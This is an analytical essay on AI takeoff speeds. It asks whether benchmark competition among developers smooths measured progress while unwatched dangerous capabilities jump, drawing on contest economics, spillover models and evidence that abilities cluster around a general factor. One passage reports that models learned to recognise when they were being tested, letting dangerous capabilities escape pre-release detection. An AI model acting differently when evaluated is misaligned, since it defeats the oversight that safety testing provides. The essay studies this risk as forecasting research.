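# Does competition on benchmarks smooth AI progress while unwatched dangerous capabilities jump?

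## The claim, and what counts as a jump

Forecasters have disagreed since at least 2008 about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will gain new abilities gradually or in sudden leaps. Gradual growth would let governments and companies test safeguards on a weak version of each dangerous ability before a strong one appears. After a leap, they would have to rely on the precautions already in place. One view is that technologies improve in small steps on whatever people compete over but can leap on everything else. AI would then improve steadily on the tests that developers advertise, while its dangerous capabilities could jump unexpectedly. Dangerous capabilities are things an AI system can do that could cause serious harm if someone misused them or if the system exercised them without control.

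The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. They acquire their skills through deep learning rather than from rules written by engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes deep learning as a process in which data passes through layers of simple connected units and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the model makes mistakes. Most of the learning happens in pre-training, when the model learns to predict an enormous body of text and picks up grammar, facts and many skills that developers did not specifically target. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are more targeted. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples that developers choose for a purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program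 or a person scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier is the best result any system has achieved by a given date, and a step is the amount by which one new system raises it. A competed-on metric is a score on which developers gain customers, prestige or money by beating one another. A targeted evaluation is a test designed to measure one capability, whether or not anyone competes on it.

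### Christiano and the chimpanzees

The claim grew out of an argument about how abruptly AI will transform the world. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, defended the gradual side. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. People who expected a more abrupt change often cited human evolution as a counterexample. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only a few million years ago, yet only humans developed science and spaceflight. They argued that if a modest change to an ape's brain had such effects, a modest change to an AI system might too.

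Christiano answered that natural selection had barely favoured chimpanzees for inventing tools, doing science or passing on knowledge, because these abilities have little to do with a chimpanzee's reproductive success. They must matter somewhat, or humans would never have appeared, but so little that simple changes which would greatly improve an ape's capacity for culture could go unused for a very long time. Selection also acts on individuals, and an individual gains almost nothing by teaching the next generation, even if the group gains a lot. When circumstances change and such abilities begin to help individuals reproduce, they can improve very fast because the improvements are easy. Christiano wrote that evolution therefore moves continuously on the narrow metric it optimises but "can change extremely rapidly on other metrics". He thought that features of human technology that nobody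 is optimising also change rapidly all the time. He expected AI's usefulness to rise smoothly because developers will be optimising for it.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the chimpanzee's position to that of a company that keeps designing better products but has no sales department. When the company starts one, sales go from near zero to millions overnight. Forecasters call improvement that would be easy to make but hasn't yet been made an overhang. The same summary reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

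Christiano used the point about neglected features only to explain why the chimpanzee case doesn't count against his view, but it also suggests a danger from AI. No developer competes for customers on skill at designing pathogens, so if a model acquires that skill, nobody will have been optimising for it. Smooth progress in usefulness is therefore no guarantee that this skill will improve smoothly too.

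### Reasons for and against

Effort smooths progress, according to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, because the more people work on something, the fewer easy gains remain for a newcomer to collect at once. Shah gives the example of a physicist who works on general relativity and one day needs abstract algebra. Years of physics make the algebra quick to learn. Because the physicist had never aimed to get better at algebra, a graph of their algebra skill would show a sharp rise, while a graph of their physics skill would show nothing unusual. This is spillover, an improvement in one capability that results from work aimed at another.

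Christiano reasons similarly about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the earlier trend in computer Go. In the discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he attributed the fast progress to how little anyone had previously invested in computer Go. He had said in the earlier exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) that such a leap happens when a field passes from lone programmers to a large laboratory, and that even then it amounts to a few years of progress.

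Eliezer Yudkowsky, the other party to that exchange and a long-standing defender of the abrupt view, responded to *Takeoff speeds* almost line by line. His strongest objection is that a smooth graph of one quantity can hide an abrupt change in its effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor reached criticality, it was almost critical, so something was certainly rising smoothly. But a chain reaction dies away if each neutron produces on average 0.999 successors, and keeps growing if each produces 1.001. The Astral Codex Ten summary gives a simpler example, in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark, while the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes, although anyone who later finds the right metric will see the same growth rate throughout. Language models already behave a little like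 this. Their error in predicting text falls smoothly as they grow, but nobody knew in advance from that curve at what size a model would start to write working programs.

Christiano replied that anyone who wants credit for foreseeing jumps has to say beforehand where they will occur. That seems fair, and it applies to gradualists too, because with enough metrics to choose from afterwards, one can find either a smooth curve or a jump in almost any history.

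Yudkowsky also draws a different lesson from the chimpanzees. He grants that progress should look somewhat different when people aim at general ability, as AI developers do and evolution did not. But brains that evolved for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other humans turned out to be good enough for building nuclear plants, with hardly any redesign. In his view, some small changes therefore have enormous and very broad effects, whatever selection favoured, and a developer could hit on one while aiming at usefulness. If he is right, competition offers less protection against jumps than Christiano thinks, even on the metric that everyone is watching.

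Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, doubts the evolutionary story itself. Ngo considers three explanations for the absence of advanced culture in other animals, with admittedly rough odds on which matters most:

- Culture is of little use to a species whose other mental skills fall below the human level (40%).
- Culture would be useful, but selection does not favour it directly (45%).
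- Culture is too complex for such a species to acquire (15%).

Only the explanation from missing selection fits Christiano's argument well, but some arithmetic supports the explanation from usefulness. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through 1/(1 − *p*) holders on average before someone loses it. That is 10 holders at 90% fidelity and 20 at 95%. A slight improvement in memory or attention could therefore double the value of culture, and the human leap would then reflect how minds work more than a past lack of selection.

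Ngo then asks whether AI developers would do any better than evolution. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book *Perceptrons*, and people may be overlooking something comparable now. Developers may also fail to specify what they want, and end up training on whatever is easiest to measure in the hope that the skill carries over. Shah responds that Christiano's argument requires only that developers keep selecting systems for usefulness, which evolution never did for culture. Even a clumsy search should make gradual progress if it has the right target. Ngo finds the argument plausible but "far from fully convincing", and the exercise moved Ngo only slightly towards expecting fast takeoff.

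The chimpanzee example probably cannot settle the matter, because it is a single case and everyone in the debate knew the outcome before explaining it. Technology offers more cases, but using them requires deciding what counts as work on a given technology. When the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was a fairly busy field. A forecaster who can choose how broadly to define the field after a jump has happened can always say that the field was neglected.

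### Three kinds of attention

"Optimised" can also refer to any of three activities, which in AI can happen separately. Developers may compete on a capability, with customers or prestige going to whoever is best at it. They, or anyone else with access to a model, may train for it by fine-tuning on examples or rewarding success in reinforcement learning. Someone may also measure it.

For coding, developers do all three: they train models to program, publish the scores and lose business when a rival's are better. Training and measurement without competition occur mainly in research. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), for instance, researchers fine-tuned models on specific tasks to study emergence, the rise of a score from near chance to well above it over a narrow range of model size or training. They were not competing for customers. Academics measure persuasion, while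 developers compete on other capabilities. Software exploitation, the use of flaws in programs to break into computers, also has targeted evaluations, but it is so similar to ordinary programming that training models to code could improve it too. Some capabilities grow for a time without anyone paying attention to them. Models were already better than experts at troubleshooting virology experiments before anyone tested them on it. Models also learned to recognise when they were being tested, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a way for dangerous capabilities to escape detection before release.

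In Shah's mechanism, training for a capability uses up its easy gains, whether or not competition prompted the training. Competition matters because it prompts so much of that training. Measurement alone doesn't use up those gains and only lets people see how the frontier moves. Even that view is imperfect, because pre-release test scores don't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. The fairest test of Christiano's claim is therefore a capability that people measured regularly but that no developer competed on or trained for. If nobody measured the capability, its discovery may come as a shock even if it grew smoothly for years.

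### Counting in years of progress

To tell a jump from ordinary fast progress one needs a unit. A research group called AI Impacts, which collected cases of abrupt technological change as a guide to what AI might do, measures progress in years. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out, the researchers take the rate at which a metric was improving before some new development, work out how many years the new gain would have taken at that rate, and subtract the years that really passed:

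jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new machine now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. Because the method subtracts the time that actually passed, it records no jump when a metric stands still for a century and then makes up exactly that century's expected progress all at once.

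The size of the jump also depends on whether the earlier trend is treated as a straight line or as steady percentage growth. At 600 units, growth of 2 units a year is a third of one percent. At that steady percentage rate, reaching 800 would take about 86 years, and the jump shrinks to 81 years. AI Impacts assumes one of these two shapes unless the data clearly show something else. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) classifies a jump of 10 to 100 years as "moderate" and a longer one as "large". A jump is "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend. The group found ten events that were both large and robust. It excluded metrics that nobody could care about.

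These thresholds are far too coarse for language models, whose whole commercial history is shorter than a "moderate" jump, but the method still works if we count in months. If the top score on a benchmark had been rising by 2 points a month and then rises by 12 in one month, that is six months of progress in one, or a five-month jump. A harder problem is that dangerous capabilities often lack earlier data points. AI Impacts will not assess a data point with fewer than two earlier ones, because there is no trend to compare it with. The remedy is retrospective testing, or running the new test on older models to find out when the capability arose.

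Even when the trend is known, four different things can look like a jump. The first is a real leap between successive systems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a one-off rise, on three of four measures, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The second is a pass/fail score that hides partial progress, so that a model that completes nine steps of a ten-step task gets the same zero as one that completes none. The third is a long gap between measurements, which can make many small steps look like one large one. The fourth is late elicitation, in which someone finds the prompt, tools or light training that brings out what a model could already do. This can be hard to tell from a real gain. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* found that fine-tuning on a task shifts the point at which the skill emerges, but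 could not determine whether the extra training had sped up a change inside the model or brought out an ability that was already there.

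## How a contest over one metric sets the size of each step

Shah expects smooth progress because effort uses up the easy gains. But rivals who compete on a metric also decide when to release their work, whether to hold some of it back and how much risk to take, and these decisions can make a step larger or smaller. Economists study such rivalries as contests, in which rivals spend effort and rewards depend on who does better.

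Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen set out the basic model in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). Two workers each produce an output that equals their effort plus some luck. The employer pays W₁ to whoever produces more and a smaller sum, W₂, to the other. An extra unit of effort is worth something only if it changes who wins, so each worker adds effort until the cost of one more unit equals

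(W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

Here g(0) measures how likely the two workers' luck is to cancel out, leaving them nearly tied. If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *s*, then g(0) is about 0.28/*s*. With a prize difference of $1,000 and an *s* of 10 units, an extra unit of output is worth about $28 to the worker. If *s* doubles to 20, that unit is worth about $14.

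The employer in this model pays nothing extra for a wider margin of victory, so a worker with a safe lead has no reason to extend it. This applies only partly to AI developers. First place on a leaderboard brings prestige whatever the margin, but customers pay for quality, so a long lead can still be worth having.

### More rivals

Suppose several developers each spend six months on a new model, and their scores vary independently around a common average with standard deviation *s*. If the runner-up releases just before the winner, the gap between their scores is the step by which the winner raises the frontier. With normally distributed scores, the expected gap is 1.13*s* for two developers, 0.54*s* for ten and 0.36*s* for a hundred. The gap shrinks because a normal distribution thins out faster and faster towards the top, so adding developers raises the expected second-best score more than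 the expected best.

This result depends on the shape of the distribution. An exponential distribution thins out at a constant rate, and the expected gap stays the same no matter how many developers compete. A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, meaning extreme results are much less rare than under a bell curve. In the example below, doubling a high score makes it one-eighth as likely.

| Distribution of scores | 2 rivals | 10 rivals | 100 rivals |
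|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.13*s* | 0.54*s* | 0.36*s* |
| Exponential | 1.00*s* | 1.00*s* | 1.00*s* |
| Pareto (tail index 3) | 0.69*s* | 1.14*s* | 2.42*s* |

Developers rarely release in that order, but a random order gives the same pattern. Of ten releases in random order, about 2.9 on average set a new record, counting the first, and of a hundred, about 5.2 do. The typical step is the expected rise after the first release divided by the expected number of later records. For normally distributed scores, it is 1.13*s* with two developers, 0.80*s* with ten and 0.60*s* with a hundred. As the number of developers increases, the typical step stays at *s* for exponential scores and grows for Pareto scores.

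It isn't clear which shape fits AI. A percentage score cannot have a heavy tail near its ceiling, but a measure with no upper limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, might. Developers' scores are also correlated, because developers hire from one another and read the same papers. If the correlation is 0.75, the gap between rivals with normally distributed scores is half what it would be if the scores were independent. But a new technique that reaches every developer at about the same time raises all their scores, and the first to release a model then shows the whole rise as a single step. This may partly explain the one-off rise with the first reasoning models.

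Adding rivals also lowers each one's chance of winning, which can discourage effort. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, weighed this loss against the benefit of more attempts. They studied 9,661 contests over 645 problems on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete for cash and public ratings. In its algorithm contests, entrants have 75 minutes to solve three problems, and an automated test suite checks their programs. Hundreds of people may enter at once, so TopCoder divides them into virtual rooms of at most 20 and awards prizes by rank within each room. People in rooms of different sizes therefore work on the same problems at the same time, and from 2004 the company assigned them to rooms at random.

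Adding competitors lowered scores across the whole distribution, and the better scores fell most in absolute terms, but the best score rose relative to the rest. When a problem combined several fields and nobody could tell beforehand which approach would work, having more competitors produced a better winning score. The loss of effort outweighed this benefit when the problem belonged to a single field with an established method.

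Rivalry on uncertain problems thus made extreme results more likely, which counts against a simple rule that more competitors mean smoother progress. But a larger lead over the average doesn't imply a larger lead over the runner-up. If results are normally distributed, adding competitors increases the winner's lead over the average and shrinks the lead over the runner-up. The contests also lasted a fixed time, so they can't show whether rivals hurry, and Boudreau and colleagues varied how many people competed, not how much risk they took.

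According to *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, which corrects an earlier theory, the most expert contestants may try harder when there are more entrants, because they expect to have to beat a higher score. If so, larger fields will discourage contestants less at the frontier, where the experts compete, than the average TopCoder score suggests.

### The risk that a rival publishes first

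A developer with an unreleased model can go on improving it, but a rival may publish something equally good in the meantime. Let q(t) be the quality that the model reaches after *t* years of work, and let *h* be the yearly rate at which rivals pre-empt it. The probability that nobody has done so by time *t* is then e^(−ht). If coming second is worth nothing, the developer should choose the release date that maximises

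q(t) × e^(−ht)

Waiting pays for as long as quality grows by a larger percentage than the risk takes away. The best moment to release is therefore when

q′(t) / q(t) = h

where q′(t) is the speed at which quality is still improving.

Suppose that quality rises with the square root of time, so early months of work add more than later ones. The left-hand side is then 1/(2t), and the best wait is 1/(2h). At a pre-emption rate of 0.5 a year, the developer waits 12 months. At a rate of 2 a year, it waits three months, and its release improves on the starting point by half as much, since the square root of a quarter is a half. In both cases, it has a 61% chance of releasing first, because the shorter wait offsets the higher pre-emption rate.

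The size of the effect depends on how quality is assumed to grow over time. If it grew in proportion to time, the same increase in rivalry would cut the wait from 24 months to six and the step to a quarter of its size. Some results have no useful half-finished version. For example, a proof with a gap in it does not establish its theorem. Rivalry can make people work faster on such results, but it cannot break them into smaller steps.

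The pre-emption rate is not fixed, because rivals also choose when to release. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models two researchers who make breakthroughs in private and decide how long to let an idea mature before disclosing it. If the two are equally able, the race has exactly one equilibrium, meaning one pair of strategies where neither researcher gains by changing only their own. In an earlier version (2013), the researchers could also differ in ability, and those who made discoveries faster let their ideas mature for longer. An unusually strong AI developer might likewise release less often and in larger steps.

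Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, supply both a more realistic model and data. Their researcher chooses the time *m* to spend on a project so as to maximise

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

The factor e^(−rm) discounts rewards that arrive later, P is the project's potential importance, and Q(m) is the share of that potential the researcher achieves. The bracket is the expected credit, where π is the chance of finishing first and θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of credit for first and second place, so the runner-up gets something, unlike in the simple rule. Researchers hurry more when first place earns much more than second, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, and when a rival is likely to be working on the problem. Important projects attract more rivals, so in this model researchers rush the most important work the most.

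To test this, Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Each entry includes objective measures of the structure's quality, such as how fine a detail the X-ray data can resolve. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would receive from facts a researcher would know beforehand, including the organism and the number of earlier papers. Teams were over 60% more likely to race for structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations than for those at the 10th. Researchers also finished the 90th-percentile structures about two and a half months sooner, when a structure typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

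To check whether important proteins are simply harder to work on, Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded consortia, which aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. The consortia spent slightly longer on important proteins, and the quality of their work fell less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two groups to competition, which they estimate saved over four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers led by the questions to expect strong competition also chose to work faster and run fewer checks. The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on quality. Among protein projects led by the same researcher, the important ones were still lower in quality, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically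 significant.

Later teams deposited better versions of the same structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Rivalry had in effect divided one improvement into two smaller ones, as the release rule implies. This was wasteful because a better structure almost always required a whole new experiment, at around $120,000 each. An AI developer that releases early can often go on training the same model, so the waste is probably smaller there. Quality in this study means how carefully teams carried out separate projects, not how far they advanced a shared frontier. The study is therefore good evidence that competition shortens waiting, but only indirect evidence about the size of steps on a benchmark.

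### Gambling from behind

So far the rivals have chosen how hard to work and when to stop. They can also choose how much risk to take, and a prize for first place can make steps larger by encouraging risk.

Suppose that the leader scores 60 on a benchmark and a rival scores 50. Safe research adds 5 points. Risky research has a one in ten chance of adding 25 points and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 2.5 points on average. If both choose the safe research, the leader wins by 65 to 55. If the rival chooses the risky research instead, it has a one in ten chance of winning with 75, which would raise the frontier by 15 points rather than 5. If the market paid in proportion to the score, the rival would prefer the safe research. The risky research is attractive only because there is a prize for coming first.

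*R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) studies players who can change the variability of their progress but not its average. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. Under a further condition, both players gamble when the race is close, and a dominant player then emerges quickly. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* similarly recommends maximising variability in a weak position and minimising it in a strong one, although an intermediate level is best in some contests.

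The leader is cautious because it has less to gain by extending its lead than to lose by letting a rival catch up. Cabral (2000) writes in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* that for the leader "things can only get worse". Cabral's players have fixed budgets and choose between two lines of research. If they choose the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them cannot change. The leader therefore wants to copy the laggard, and the laggard wants to do something different, even if it looks less promising. Cabral compares this to a sailing race in which the leading boat shadows the other. The laggard progresses more slowly on average because of its choice, so the leader tends to pull further ahead. In AI, this would give a laggard a reason to try an unusual method while the leader refines the usual one.

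How bad a gamble will a laggard accept? In the model of Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, two rivals decide at every moment whether to stay in the race and whether to play safe. The safe action yields steady progress at a rate of 1. The risky one yields progress at an average rate of 1 + π, with random variation σ. The current leader may win at any moment, and the winner gets everything. Liu's laggard always takes the risky action, however poor its average return, until the gap becomes so large that it pays to drop out. The leader's choice depends on π:

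- If the risky action is no better on average than the safe one (π ≤ 0), the leader never takes it.
- If it is somewhat better, the leader takes it only when the laggard is close to giving up, in order to drive the laggard out.
- If it is much better relative to its variability, both take it all the time, as they would a good investment.

When the risky action is no better on average, a larger prize relative to the cost of competing keeps the laggard in the race and gambling even when it is further behind the leader. This is one way large winner-take-all prizes could produce more large steps. Liu also finds that winner-take-all is the best design only when the organiser's budget is small. However, the model doesn't include sudden leaps, because risk makes a player's progress fluctuate continuously. It shows who will accept more variation, but the size of any leap depends on the gambles a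 technology offers.

All these results except those on variability in multiround contests assume two players. Cabral warned that this assumption matters, because the leader's best course is far less clear in a sailing race with many boats. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) finds that with many competitors, everyone starts by taking the maximum risk. In the last period, everyone except the leader still does, and the leader plays safe only if the lead is large enough. Data on mutual funds, whose managers compete to rank above similar funds, support this account. When several AI developers compete and the leader is only slightly ahead, all of them, including the leader, might therefore take more risks than the two-player models suggest.

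Competition can also discourage bold projects. In *Leveraging resistance to change and the skunk works model of innovation*, Fosfuri and Rønde (2009) describe how some DuPont researchers in the 1950s wanted to replace nylon with polyester in car tyres. The company's production engineers responded by improving nylon enough to persuade management to shelve polyester. Researchers who expect such resistance may choose a modest project that nobody will fight. Fosfuri and Rønde analyse the remedy of isolating the research team from the rest of the company, which makes radical projects, and presumably larger steps, more likely.

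### Payment per record

Rewards can also make the published steps smaller than the steps in underlying ability. The Ukrainian pole vaulter Sergey Bubka broke the outdoor world record 17 times between 1984 and 1994. Ten of those records added one centimetre, the smallest increment allowed, including the last nine, from 6.06 to 6.14 metres. Meeting organisers and sponsors reportedly paid Bubka a bonus for each record. An athlete who can already clear nine centimetres more than the record earns nine bonuses by raising it a centimetre at a time, but only one by raising it all at once.

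Holding back works only while no rival is close. If a rival can clear the next height, an athlete who holds back may lose both the record and the bonus. Bubka's early steps were larger. In Rome in 1984, the Frenchman Thierry Vigneron took the record with 5.91 metres, and Bubka took it back minutes later with 5.94. The next record, in 1985, added six centimetres and made Bubka the first person to clear six metres, which carried its own prestige. The case is only suggestive, since an athlete near the limit of human ability might improve by a centimetre at a time without any bonus.

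A developer with a much stronger model in reserve could release just enough of an improvement to retake first place, since each new top score earns publicity. The top public score would then rise smoothly even if the model's abilities had jumped during training. Anyone who wanted to detect the jump would have to test the unreleased model.

### When competition smooths progress and when it does the opposite

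Rivals can keep steps small only if they stay in the race, and a large lead tends to make them give up. Theorists call this the discouragement effect. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a tug-of-war in which a player must get a certain number of wins ahead to take the prize. As one player's lead grows, the other stops trying even when the finish is still far away, and the leader can then ease off too. Total effort stays well below the value of the prize, however long the contest. Effort can approach that value only if any lead remains reversible, for instance because an outside event occasionally sends the players back to the start. In AI, a new training method might wipe out the leader's advantage and so keep rivals competing, but its arrival could itself cause a jump in performance.

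Slow feedback can also make progress uneven. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models investors who take turns trying to innovate with a risky technology whose results arrive after a delay. They alternate between periods of declining investment and complete pauses, and the pauses disappear if the delay is short enough. A developer that must wait months to learn whether a large training run has worked faces this kind of delay.

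The size of each step also depends on whether rivals can see each other's methods. In a later experiment on TopCoder, programmers competed to write software for analysing genetic sequences. One group could read every interim solution as soon as someone submitted it, while another saw only the scores. Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, reports that scores in the sharing group rose smoothly and eventually clustered near the maximum, while progress in the other group was less stable. But the sharing group tried fewer approaches, and Innovation Growth Lab concludes that secrecy until the end may work better when nobody yet has a viable solution. Sharing may therefore smooth progress partly by discouraging the unusual ideas that could have produced a jump.

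Competition should smooth progress on a metric most when several rivals are close together, a partial improvement is worth releasing, results come quickly and the runner-up still earns something. It is more likely to make the steps larger when first place takes nearly everything, developers who are behind can try long shots and outcomes are heavy-tailed. If one developer is so far ahead that the others give up, it no longer fears that a rival will release first, so the pressure to release early disappears.

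AI developers probably work under a mixture of these conditions, since several compete closely for large rewards but each major training run is slow and expensive. Progress on a metric they compete on should therefore come in many small steps and an occasional large one. If it is mainly laggards who gamble, they should make a disproportionate share of the large steps. If the leader makes them just as often, either the leads were too small to be worth protecting or a new method became available to everyone at once.

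## What the theory implies for capabilities outside the contest

The contestants in Lazear and Rosen's tournament perform only one task, but an AI developer divides its staff and computing power among many kinds of training. Competition over one score also affects how the developer divides those resources. Economists call this a multitask problem.

Paying for one part of a job encourages work and also moves attention towards the part that pays. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters, who expected teachers to work harder, could be right, and so could opponents, who expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

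A bonus for one task can harm or help an unpaid one, depending on whether the two are substitutes or complements. Tasks are substitutes if doing more of one makes the other harder to fit in, as when both take up lesson time. They are complements if doing more of one makes the other easier. A bonus for teaching basic skills harms creative thinking if the two are substitutes and helps it if they are complements, so Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a larger bonus for complements than for substitutes.

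In the model, the best contract sometimes includes no bonus. A homeowner can see whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure how careful the builder is. If punctuality and care draw on the same limited attention and a careless job is worthless, the best contract pays a fixed sum, even though punctuality is easy to reward. This works only because people in the model do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the client asks.

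An employer wants the unpaid task done, but most people would be glad if AI developers neglected their models' ability to design pathogens. Competition over coding scores is therefore helpful if it draws effort away from such abilities, but harmful if work on coding also improves them.

### Spillovers in a model of benchmarks

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt the multitask model to AI benchmarks. A developer puts amounts of effort *a* into several activities, such as pre-training and fine-tuning. Its scores are

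y = Aa + noise

where the matrix A records how far a unit of each activity raises each score. The effort costs ½aᵀCa, so every further unit costs more than the one before. (The superscript T swaps rows and columns.) The weights *v* state how much each score counts. A benchmark designer sets them in the original model, but they can equally stand for what customers and the press reward.

An extra unit of each activity earns Aᵀv and costs Ca. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives

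a = C⁻¹Aᵀv

expected scores = Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ

Each diagonal entry of M shows how much a capability improves when developers compete on it. The off-diagonal entries, or spillovers, show how much a capability improves when developers compete on another. A capability with zero weight therefore still improves if it shares a useful activity with one that has nonzero weight.

Suppose there are two capabilities, one competed-on and one dangerous. A unit of general training raises the competed-on capability by 1 and the dangerous one by 0.6. A unit of benchmark-specific training raises the competed-on capability by 1 and does nothing for the other. If C is the identity matrix, so that both activities are equally costly and don't get in each other's way, then

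A = [[1, 1], [0.6, 0]] and M = [[2, 0.6], [0.6, 0.36]]

| Situation | General training | Specific training | Competed-on capability | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition on the first capability only, v = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Competition on both, v = (1, 1) | 1.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.96 |
| v = (1, 0), general training costs half as much | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| v = (1, 0), specific training costs half as much | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |

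Competing on the dangerous capability makes it 60% stronger. But nearly two-thirds of that higher level arrives even when nobody competes on it.

The competed-on capability rises from 2 to 3 whether general or specific training gets cheaper, so someone who watched only the leaderboard could not tell which had happened. But the dangerous capability doubles if general training gets cheaper and doesn't change if specific training does.

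Substitution makes competition matter more. Suppose the two activities draw on the same staff and chips, so that the off-diagonal entries of C are 0.5 instead of zero. With competition on the first capability only, that capability reaches 1.33 and the dangerous one reaches 0.4. With competition on both, the first reaches 1.73 and the dangerous one more than doubles to 0.88, because developers move resources out of benchmark-specific training.

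None of this makes the dangerous capability jump. If the weight on the first capability rises gradually from 1 to 2, that capability rises from 2 to 4 and the dangerous one from 0.6 to 1.2, a gain of 0.3 for every unit the first gains. Each small step on the leaderboard therefore brings a smaller step in the dangerous capability. A sudden discovery that made general training more efficient would raise both at once, so the leaderboard would show it too.

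Haupt and colleagues relax the assumption of linearity in an appendix. M then depends on how much effort developers are already making, so a spillover that is negligible today could become large later. They still assume that the best choice of effort changes continuously with the weights, which rules out a jump when rewards change gradually.

Another appendix replaces the single developer with two rivals who compete for a prize. If the weights are scaled so that the noise in the total score has a standard deviation of 1, each rival's effort is 0.28 × (prize difference) × C⁻¹Aᵀv. The same 0.28 appears in Lazear and Rosen's tournament with normally distributed luck. A bigger prize increases all activities by the same proportion.

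That may be too simple. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contestants who divide their time between creative work, which depends on expertise, and mechanistic work that anybody can do, such as trying out many settings. Compared with someone working alone, weaker contestants put too much time into mechanistic work, while stronger ones do not. If AI developers behave similarly, a weaker developer's leaderboard gains will come more from benchmark-specific training and have smaller spillovers to other capabilities.

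Qiu and colleagues support the model with nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used a greater number of creative techniques than weaker contestants, but about the same number of mechanistic techniques. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of effort. But all the scripts came from contests, so they can't show how the same people would have worked without rivals.

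Costs may also push developers towards narrow training. Haupt and colleagues estimated the cheapest way to improve a small model's performance on individual test questions, using a model with 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning was cheapest for half the questions, reinforcement learning for about a third and pre-training for only 14%. Improving performance on a question in the pre-training group typically cost 29 times as much as on one in the fine-tuning group. A developer that wanted to raise its average score as cheaply as possible would often choose fine-tuning, which probably affects fewer other capabilities than pre-training does. The balance could be different for the largest models.

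### Do all abilities rise together?

The assumed spillover of 0.6 could be much too low. If one general ability determines performance on every test, a dangerous capability will rise along with benchmark scores, and it will hardly matter whether anyone competes on that capability.

Researchers look for such an ability much as psychologists look for general intelligence. They collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and find the weighted sum that explains the most variation between models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard. A single sum explained 79% of the variation, whereas random data of the same size would rarely give more than 15%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks to one factor. In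 *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), the figure is 80% for 14 models on 950 metrics, and the rest is spread over many small components, with no clear second ability.

Subject matter makes surprisingly little difference to how benchmarks rank models. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between rankings from benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between rankings from benchmarks in different categories. Zhu used scores on other benchmarks to predict scores on tests of professional and agentic work. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor model explained 81%.

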